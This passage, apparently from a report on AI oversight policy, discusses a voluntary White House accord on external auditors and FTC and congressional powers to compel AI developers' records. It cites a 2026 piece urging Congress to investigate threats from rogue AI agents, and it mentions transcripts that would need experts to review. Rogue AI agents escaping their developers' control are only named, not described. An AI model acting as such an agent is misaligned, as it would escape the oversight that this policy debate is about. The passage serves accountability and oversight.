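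The White House accord commits its signatories to independent external auditors, but it is voluntary and does not guarantee access to transcripts. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge as unenforceable because companies could simply stop being "morally bound".

US authorities can already compel some evidence. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI developers and can demand internal documents, although it usually keeps them confidential. Congress can also subpoena records. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urges Congress to hold an inquiry that examines systemic failures and leads to meaningful regulation. A congressional committee could demand all the Hugging Face transcripts, but to read them it would still need technical experts and someone to supply a great deal of computing power.
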